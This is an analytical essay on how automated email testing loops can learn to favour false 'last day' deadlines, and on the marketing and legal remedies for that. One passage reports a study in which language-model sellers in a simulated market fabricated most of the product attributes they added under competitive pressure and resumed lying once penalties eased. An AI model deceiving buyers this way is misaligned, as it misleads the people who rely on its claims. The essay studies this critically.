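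1. Split users at random and show one group a changed set of ads, usually for about three months.
2. Then show both groups the same ads.
3. Compare their clicks. Since the ads are now identical, any gap comes from what the groups saw before.

This method produces no result until the three months are over. To track the change as it happened, Google also showed the new ads each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old ones. The long-term group and the fresh sample saw the same ads that day, but the fresh sample had previously been seeing the old ones.

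In *Focusing on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report that people's willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level across ten changes to Google's ad system. They found that the change was driven by the quality of the ads people had seen earlier, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures and worked for Google.

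The shop could copy this design by sending one group false deadlines and another group plain messages for three months, then sending everyone the same plain email. If the first group bought less after that email, the difference would measure the sales lost because customers trusted the shop less.

A bandit that chooses a new variant for every email would not detect that loss, and might attribute it to the wrong message. Suppose a customer receives the false deadline on Monday and learns it was false. On Friday she receives the plain message and ignores it because she no longer believes the shop. The bandit records Friday's lost sale against the plain message. If every customer gets a mixture of the two messages, distrust lowers the sales rates of both, and the false deadline can still outsell the plain message while the shop's total sales fall.

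Keeping each customer on one variant for months would fix the attribution. An easier precaution is a holdout group, a set of users who see none of the changes under test. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes these groups at platforms like Facebook, where comparing them with everyone else shows the cumulative effect of thousands of experiments. A holdout group could show the shop that its emails were doing damage, but not which ones.

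### Penalties and guardrails

Amazon's formula applies a weighted penalty to unsubscribes, so enough extra sales can offset any number of them. A guardrail metric sets a limit that holds regardless of sales. If the shop rejects any variant with an unsubscribe rate above 0.3%, it rejects the false deadline, at 1.0%, however well it sells. Below the limit, the unsubscribe rate has no effect on which variant wins, so a variant at 0.29% is at no disadvantage to one at 0.1%.

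A guardrail can also lead to a better design. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which advertisers could add extra links to their ads. Bing wanted to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. Revenue rose, but engagement fell and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the ads took up more space. When Bing compensated by showing fewer ads, the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars more per year, with no net harm to users. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their book, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that judging tests by revenue alone could lead a company to fill its site with ads.

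A guardrail needs careful wording. If the rule is "no significant increase in unsubscribes", a new email will nearly always pass a small test. Suppose 1 of 1,000 recipients unsubscribes from the old email and 2 of 1,000 from the new one. The difference isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a true increase of about 0.4 percentage points. Analytics Toolkit's *Designing successful A/B tests in Email Marketing* recommends a non-inferiority test instead. The shop decides what increase it could tolerate, say 0.2 points, and accepts the new email only if the data rule out anything larger. The new email would fail this test with the counts above, but would just pass with 10 and 20 unsubscribes from 10,000 recipients each.

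### Constrained bandits

A constrained bandit builds the limit into the algorithm. If variant k earns an average of r_k per recipient and loses a share u_k of its recipients, the bandit looks for the traffic shares x_k that solve

$$\max_x \sum_k x_k r_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_k u_k \le b, \quad \sum_k x_k = 1, \quad x_k \ge 0$$

where b is the highest average unsubscribe rate that the operator will accept. Since the bandit doesn't know r_k and u_k in advance, it has to estimate them as it goes. One common method works like this:

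1. Start with a price λ of zero for an unsubscribe.
2. For each variant, draw a plausible profit and unsubscribe rate from the data so far, as in Thompson sampling.
3. Send the variant with the highest profit minus λ times its unsubscribe rate.
4. If the recipient unsubscribes, raise λ. If not, lower it very slightly, but never below zero. The size of these steps depends on b, so that λ rises whenever the average rate is above the limit.
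5. Repeat with the next recipient.

With b at 0.3%, the shop's bandit still sends the false deadline to about 22% of recipients, because 22% at a rate of 1.0% and 78% at 0.1% average out to 0.3%. The price λ settles near $13.33, the break-even cost from before, because the two messages are equally attractive at that price. Any limit between 0.1% and 1.0% leads to the same price and only changes how many people receive the false deadline.

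So a limit on the *average* still allows some false deadlines. An operator who wants to eliminate them has to apply the limit to each variant separately.

### Penalising sellers through complaints

A shop that profits from false deadlines may not want to change what its tests reward. A marketplace can make misleading buyers less profitable by lowering the ranking or rating of sellers that do it, but it usually can't check what sellers claim about their products.

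In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market to test a penalty based on complaints alone. The sellers were four language models from 2024 and 2025: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. The products came from real catalogues, so the researchers could check which of the attributes the sellers added were true.

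Telling the sellers to be honest did not work well. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes they added were false, despite an instruction to list only attributes the product really had. The abstract describes this as fabrication in a majority of listings, but the paper defines the rate as a share of added attributes. One of the two prompts that applied the pressure also told sellers to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take as permission to ignore the honesty instruction. Fabrication was also high with the other prompt, though, so that can't be the whole explanation. But four of the five newer models that Tang and colleagues tested made few unsupported claims even without being asked to be honest, so these rates may reflect older models more than sellers in general.

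The penalty uses the complaint rate D, which mixes justified and mistaken complaints:

$$D = p_{\text{det}}\,H + p_{\text{false}}\,(1-H) + \text{noise}$$

Here H is the harm from false claims, p_det is the chance that a misled buyer complains, and p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. After each round, the seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, recovers a little and then loses

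$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

The constant c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The allowance τ is 7.5%, which is 1.5 times the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. An honest seller with complaints from 5% of buyers therefore receives no penalty, while a seller at 20% is penalised for the 12.5 points above the allowance. This λ, which is separate from the bandit's price, makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. At their value of 3.6, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation.

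The allowance did protect honest sellers, who kept all of their sales. Without it they kept 89%, and under a strong flat penalty on every complaint they kept 91%.

The penalty alone, however, barely changed what the sellers wrote. A language model may not connect lost sales to the waterproofing it invented two rounds earlier. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection step, which inserts a short note into the seller's prompt when its reputation falls. The note reads "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and instructs the seller to reverse the change, without mentioning honesty. Sellers went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered, so a version with memory keeps a similar note in the prompt for the rest of the run.

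To find out which part mattered, they compared several groups:

| What the seller experienced | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant note at the same moments, no penalty | almost none |
| The same irrelevant note, with the penalty | almost none |
| The penalty and the reflection note, with memory | down 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, 17 and 34 for the two closed ones |

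Llama's fabrication rate settled at about 20% and Gemma's at about 16%. Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, as opposed to obedience. That seems too strong, because the note with memory is close to an instruction. It states that the last change caused the fall, that reversing it brought sales back, and that the seller must not reintroduce it. No group received that note without the penalty, so the comparison can't show whether the models learned from a loss or did what the note said. Yang and colleagues also report that a note shown in every round produced honesty whether or not lying was penalised.

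A marketplace can impose the penalty, but someone on the seller's side has to add the reflection note, because it goes in the seller's own prompt. Sellers would have a reason to add it if the penalty reduced their sales enough. A bandit wouldn't need the note if complaints were recorded for each variant. If its only data were the seller's falling sales, it couldn't tell which variant was responsible, because a poor reputation lowers the sales of every variant. The shop's bandit has the same problem with lost trust.

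All of this took place in a simulated market of 30 sellers over five or six rounds. A formula generated the complaints, so no buyer had to notice that a product wasn't waterproof, find the complaints page and decide that complaining was worth the trouble.

### Lies that nobody notices

Victims who never notice a lie don't complain about it. A customer who bought just before midnight has little reason to look up the price the next day. In Yang and colleagues' formula, if only 5% of misled buyers complain, a seller whose every claim is false gets the same complaint rate as an honest one and receives no penalty. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty stops working when complaints look like noise, and say the remedy is a better complaint signal. Such a signal may not exist for claims that customers can't easily check.

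If two false deadlines sell equally well, a penalty on complaints also favors the one that fewer customers see through. A shop that raises its price for one day after each "last chance" email would score better than one that leaves the price alone, because a customer who checks would see the higher price and believe the deadline was real.

The unsubscribe rate has a similar weakness because a message can lower it without treating readers any better. Suppose the generator writes a version of the false-deadline email with the unsubscribe link in tiny grey type, and the rate drops from 1.0% to 0.2%. At $20 per lost subscriber, this version is worth $0.68 per recipient and the plain message $0.58, so the corrected objective now favours an email that has a hard-to-see unsubscribe link as well as a false deadline.

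The unsubscribe rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the message. MarTech's *Email retention after Gmail’s ‘Manage Subscriptions’ rollout* reports that unsubscribe rates rose by an average of 50–150% across one agency's clients after Gmail made leaving mailing lists easier. If both of the shop's rates doubled, the break-even cost would fall from $13.33 to $6.67 even though neither email had changed. A fixed guardrail might then reject emails that had passed the month before.

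### Guessing what a subscriber is worth

The formula needs a value for L, and estimates vary enough to change which message wins. *The Cost of an Unsubscribe*, from the marketing software company Bluecore, puts the loss at $17.92 in revenue for a retailer with an average order of $50. If the shop's average order is also $50, its $30 margin is 60% of revenue, so the loss in profit is about $10.75. That is below the $13.33 threshold, so the false deadline wins, whereas using the revenue figure for L would favor the plain message.

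Damgaard and Gravert's estimate is just as sensitive to the discount rate. The same 0.62 kroner a month makes a lost donor worth about $42 at a rate of 2%, $14 at 10% and $7 at 20%. A charity's donors differ from a shop's customers, but the range shows how much one assumption can matter. A marketing manager with a sales target for this quarter can justify putting a low value on a lost customer without saying anything false.

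### Slow measurements and fast loops

Google's studies took about three months each, but a system that tests a new batch of messages every hour can fill half its pool with messages containing false deadlines within days, even if the deadlines increase sales by only a realistic amount. The first long-term result therefore applies to messages that the system stopped sending long before.

Small senders don't have enough recipients to measure the effect on later sales. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.9% with 80% power would take about 300,000 people in each group.

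Google trained a model to predict long-term effects from measurements available within a short test. The model had few examples to learn from because each required a three-month study. Hohnhold and colleagues also left out changes to the look of the page, which they found much harder to model than changes in which ads appeared or how many. Changes in wording may be more like the changes they left out. A bandit that maximises the model's prediction will also favour messages whose long-term harm the model underestimates.

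A slow measurement can still be useful if the operator slows the testing loop to match. The shop could let the bandit choose freely among approved messages but add a new framing, such as deadlines or shortages, only after a three-month study. That would give up much of the speed that made automated testing attractive.

### Senders who will not come back

All of these corrections assume that the sender will want something from the reader later. A seller that plans to close its account after one campaign and open another under a new name loses nothing when a reader unsubscribes, and its ruined reputation lasts a few days. L is then zero, so the false deadline wins at any unsubscribe rate. This couldn't happen in Yang and colleagues' market, because every seller stayed until the end.

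A subscriber can also become less valuable over time to a sender who otherwise behaves normally. A political campaign with a year to go has good reason to protect its mailing list. In the last week before the election, it loses almost nothing when a donor unsubscribes, unless it plans to reuse or sell the list. A false deadline that failed under the formula in January could therefore pass under the same formula in late October, when the campaign is probably sending the most email.

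## Legal liability when nobody intended to manipulate

A seller that plans to disappear after one campaign can ignore unsubscribes, but it may still face legal liability. Consumer-protection rules differ in what a regulator or customer has to prove about the sender's state of mind. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an authority can generally have a false deadline stopped without proving that anyone at the company knew it was false, though making the company pay can require more proof.

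### Rules that look only at the message

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the broadest American rule, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. The shop's midnight deadline meets both conditions.

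That test does not consider the sender's intentions. *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC's Cease and Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026), a legal summary, lists fraudulent intent and damage among the things the agency does not have to prove. The agency also does not need to find anyone who was deceived by the claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Learnings From FTC's Ruling Against Free Offer Advertising* (2024). If a practice mainly affects one group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. So if a bandit learned to send deadlines mostly to elderly customers, their understanding could become the standard even though nobody had chosen to target them.

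Refunds are harder to get because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that one of the FTC's main powers allows only court orders to stop a practice, not awards of money. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the FTC could still seek money by first winning in its own administrative court, then persuading a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. On 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled that the first step is unconstitutional for deceptive advertising claims, in a case about Intuit's "free" tax software. The ruling concerned who may decide such cases and did not change the definition of deception.

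The FTC also has few staff for the job. Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, argues that existing law already covers automated deception but is not enforced enough. The FTC pursues a few dozen cases a year, compared with 358,882 reports of online fraud in 2023. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, though they can under state consumer laws. Dickinson lists the sellers hardest to sue, including "fly-by-nighters" who disappear, companies that take too little from each person to justify a lawsuit, and sites whose changing interfaces make it difficult for customers to sue as a group. An automated testing system could easily create this last problem by showing a different variant to each of fifty groups of customers.

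The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also applies without proof of intent. Article 6 covers false information likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. Article 11 requires member states to let courts or authorities stop such practices without proof of loss, intention or negligence. The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive to an apparent clerical error in 2015, after the Hungarian cable company UPC gave one customer the wrong dates for a bill. The court held that it did not matter that the error was unintentional or that it affected only one person.

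Britain replaced its version of these rules with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide that a company broke the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously it had to go to court or negotiate. In 2024 the discount site Wowcher agreed to change its selling practices after the CMA raised concerns about countdown timers and claims such as "Running out!". In November 2025 the CMA opened an investigation under the new Act, which is not a finding of wrongdoing, into whether the furniture retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when it said they would.

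The 2024 Act makes more allowance for innocent mistakes in criminal cases. A trader can defend itself by showing that the offence resulted from a mistake or another cause outside its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A trader that never checked the generator's output would struggle to show that it took those precautions.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The preamble includes designs that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". The article does not apply to a shop's own emails, and it excludes anything that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law already covers. A fake countdown on a marketplace would therefore usually fall under the directive.

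### Rules that require knowledge

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the U.S. federal law on commercial email, prohibits sending a subject line that the sender knows would be likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact (15 U.S.C. § 7704). The ban also applies if the sender has "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", which lets a court infer knowledge from the information the sender had, without an admission or an incriminating memo.

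Under CAN-SPAM, the FTC and state attorneys general can get an order against a deceptive subject line without proving the sender's state of mind. A state must prove knowledge to recover damages, which are up to $250 per email, with a limit of $2 million that a court can triple if the violation was willful and knowing. Email recipients cannot sue under the Act, but it allows state laws against falsity and deception in email.

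Washington has such a law, the Commercial Electronic Mail Act of 1998. Two customers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy over emails that said a 50% discount was ending when it then continued, and "today only" offers that lasted longer. Old Navy argued that the Act prohibited only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court disagreed and held that any false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email violates the Act. Receiving the email is itself the injury, so a customer could claim $500 without having lost anything.

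The vote was 5–4, according to K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits* (2025). The dissenting justices argued that legislators in the dial-up era wanted to stop disguised spam, which cost people money to download, and did not mean to punish ordinary false advertising more severely just because it appeared in a subject line. Their reading of the history is reasonable, but the majority's reading fits the law's wording better.

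Cooley's *Washington's CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits in the year after the decision, compared with eight in the previous two decades. In one example from Law360's *A Look At The Wave Of 2025 Email Marketing Suits In Wash*, the cosmetics chain Ulta allegedly sent an email announcing the last day of a 50% discount. According to Ballard Spahr's *Evergreen Pastures CEMA Claims Gain Momentum One Year After Brown* (2026), none of the plaintiffs claimed to have read the email they were suing over. Retailers argued that CAN-SPAM overrides the state law. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* describes how a federal judge rejected this argument in a case against Nike in January 2026, and National Law Review reports the same result for Skechers in May.

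Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) then adopted the knowledge standard from CAN-SPAM and cut the damages from $500 to $100 per email, or actual damages if they are greater. Earlier drafts would also have required the false statement to be material and the customer to have relied on it, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the final version left these requirements out.

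By its own terms, Washington's amended anti-spam law governs every lawsuit filed on or after 11 June 2026, including lawsuits over older emails. Only cases filed before that date stay under the old rules. Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the changes as not retroactive.

### The cost of one false "last day" email

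Suppose the shop tests its two messages on a list of a million Americans, and the false one has "last day" in its subject line. The bandit splits the first 20,000 emails evenly, then sends the false version to 97% of the rest, which makes about 960,000 false emails in total. Washington has about 2.3% of the country's population, so roughly 22,000 of them go to people there.

At $100 each, the shop could owe those recipients $2.2 million. Under the old $500 rule, it would have been $11 million. The false deadline earned the shop about $115,000 in extra profit across the whole country, assuming the example's 20% gain and a $30 margin per sale. With the 1.5% gain that Qubit reported for time limits, the extra profit would have been less than $9,000.

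The shop might never be sued, or might settle for less. If q is the chance of having to pay in full, the false deadline loses money on average once q exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{m\,(p_B-p_A)}{0.023 \times \$100} = \frac{\$0.12}{\$2.30} \approx 5\%$$

where m is the margin and the p's are the two sales rates. With the 1.5% gain, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. A bandit that counts only sales will still choose the false deadline, because a lawsuit arrives even later than a refund.

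The $2.2 million covers one email. A second false "last day" subject line the following week would double it, and plaintiffs often add claims under the state's general consumer law. But the Act applies only to subject lines. If the shop moved the deadline into the body of the email, customers would have to sue under the general law and prove actual damages. Many email tests vary the subject line, so automated testing concentrates on the part of the email that risks the largest damages.

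### Rules that mention purpose

The EU directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Item 7 bans false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time, made "in order to elicit an immediate decision" and to deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. Britain's 2024 Act has a close equivalent.

Read literally, the phrase "in order to" in item 7 gives a shop that automates its messages an argument that nobody there wanted to rush customers and the bandit algorithm was only counting sales. A regulator could answer that a false deadline has no use except to rush customers, so its purpose is obvious from the wording. If that failed, the regulator could turn to Article 6, which has no such phrase, but it would then have to show something it does not have to prove under item 7, that the deadline was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

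The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The word "effect" means that nobody has to have intended the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require that the technique itself be intentional. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulation from its training data or from feedback, even if its provider did not intend it. An automated testing loop can learn manipulation from feedback in this way.

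The ban still probably doesn't cover the shop. It applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide something they otherwise would not have, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Buying running shoes a day early is not significant harm. The ban could cover a loop that sold high-interest loans to people in debt, particularly if the losses built up over many messages. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

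The planned Digital Fairness Act may deal with manipulative design more directly, but it is not law. The Commission's 2026 work programme schedules a proposal for the last quarter of the year, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text.

For a false deadline that nobody meant to send, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule and remedy | Sender's state of mind |
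|---|---|
| FTC Act, order to stop | Irrelevant |
| FTC Act, refunds through the two-step route | A reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| CAN-SPAM, order to stop | Irrelevant |
| CAN-SPAM, damages for a state | Actual or implied knowledge |
| Washington's email law, lawsuits since 11 June 2026 | Actual or implied knowledge |
| EU directive, Article 6, order to stop | Irrelevant |
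| EU directive, item 7 | Purpose of prompting an immediate decision, perhaps inferred from the claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Irrelevant for the effect, unsettled for the technique |

### Test logs as evidence

If the shop says it did not know, its records become important. The bandit's own data would support that claim, since four numbers show only that one identifier sold better than another, but most companies keep much more data than that.

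A testing dashboard may display each subject line beside its sales. If a manager used that page to send the winner to everyone, the log shows that she could see which claim had won. If the shop asked the model for urgency without supplying an end date, the prompt shows that the shop wanted pressure and gave the model no facts to base it on. If the shop also fed results back to a language model, the model's output may include a sentence explaining that the deadline raised sales.

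None of this proves that anyone knew the deadline was *false*. To know that, someone has to compare the email with the shop's pricing plans, which another department may keep. Washington's amended law refers to the "person's" knowledge, and a company can be a person, but the amendment doesn't explain how to treat facts that are split between two departments. The phrase "knowledge fairly implied" seems well suited to this case. Knowledge is much easier to imply after the first midnight passes and the price stays the same, because a shop that sends "last day" again that evening already has the information it needs to know the claim is false.

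A customer's complaint that the sale never ended would be worse for the shop than any dashboard.

The logs can also be used to prove that a claim was material, as Section 5 requires, or likely to change a decision, as Article 6 requires. Lawyers normally argue this from the wording or from surveys. Here, the shop ran a randomised experiment and recorded 40 extra sales. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but the shop considered it good enough to act on.

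Deleting the logs would not help under rules that depend only on the message, since customers still have the emails. A careful sender can benefit from keeping them, because when a state seeks damages under CAN-SPAM, the U.S. Code lets the court consider whether the company had reasonable procedures to prevent violations and followed them with due care. A record of checks against live prices would be good evidence that it did.

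Hiring a vendor and asking no questions is risky too. Internet access providers can also sue under CAN-SPAM over a pattern of deceptive subject lines. In those suits, a company can be liable if it pays someone else to send the emails while "consciously avoiding knowing" about the violations.

### Manipulative copy that stays lawful

An alarm company can generally email people about real burglaries on their street, however much the emails frighten them. The EU's list of banned practices prohibits claims about the danger to consumers or their families if they don't buy only if those claims are materially inaccurate. The directive also prohibits aggressive practices, but these involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and a single alarming email is unlikely to qualify. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but must show substantial injury that consumers could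 not reasonably avoid.

EU law prohibits traders from explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy, even when it is true. The guilt trip "Don't let your family down" is not on the EU's list of practices that are always banned.

Exaggeration is mostly safe legally. The Washington Supreme Court said that "Best Deals of the Year" does not break the state's email law, even if a better sale comes along later, because it is opinion or hyperbole. How long a promotion lasts is a fact, so a false "ends tonight" can break the law. An automated testing loop that can no longer use "ends tonight" could select "you'll regret missing this" instead, with little legal risk.

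Real deadlines are lawful too, even if a shop sets them only to hurry people. But a literally true message can still be deceptive, because the FTC's test covers omissions and misleading impressions. For example, "Only three left at this price" could be deceptive if readers take it to mean the product is about to sell out.

These rules largely don't apply to political fundraising. Washington's law covers only emails that promote property, goods or services for sale or lease, so it doesn't cover a candidate's fundraising email with a made-up midnight deadline.
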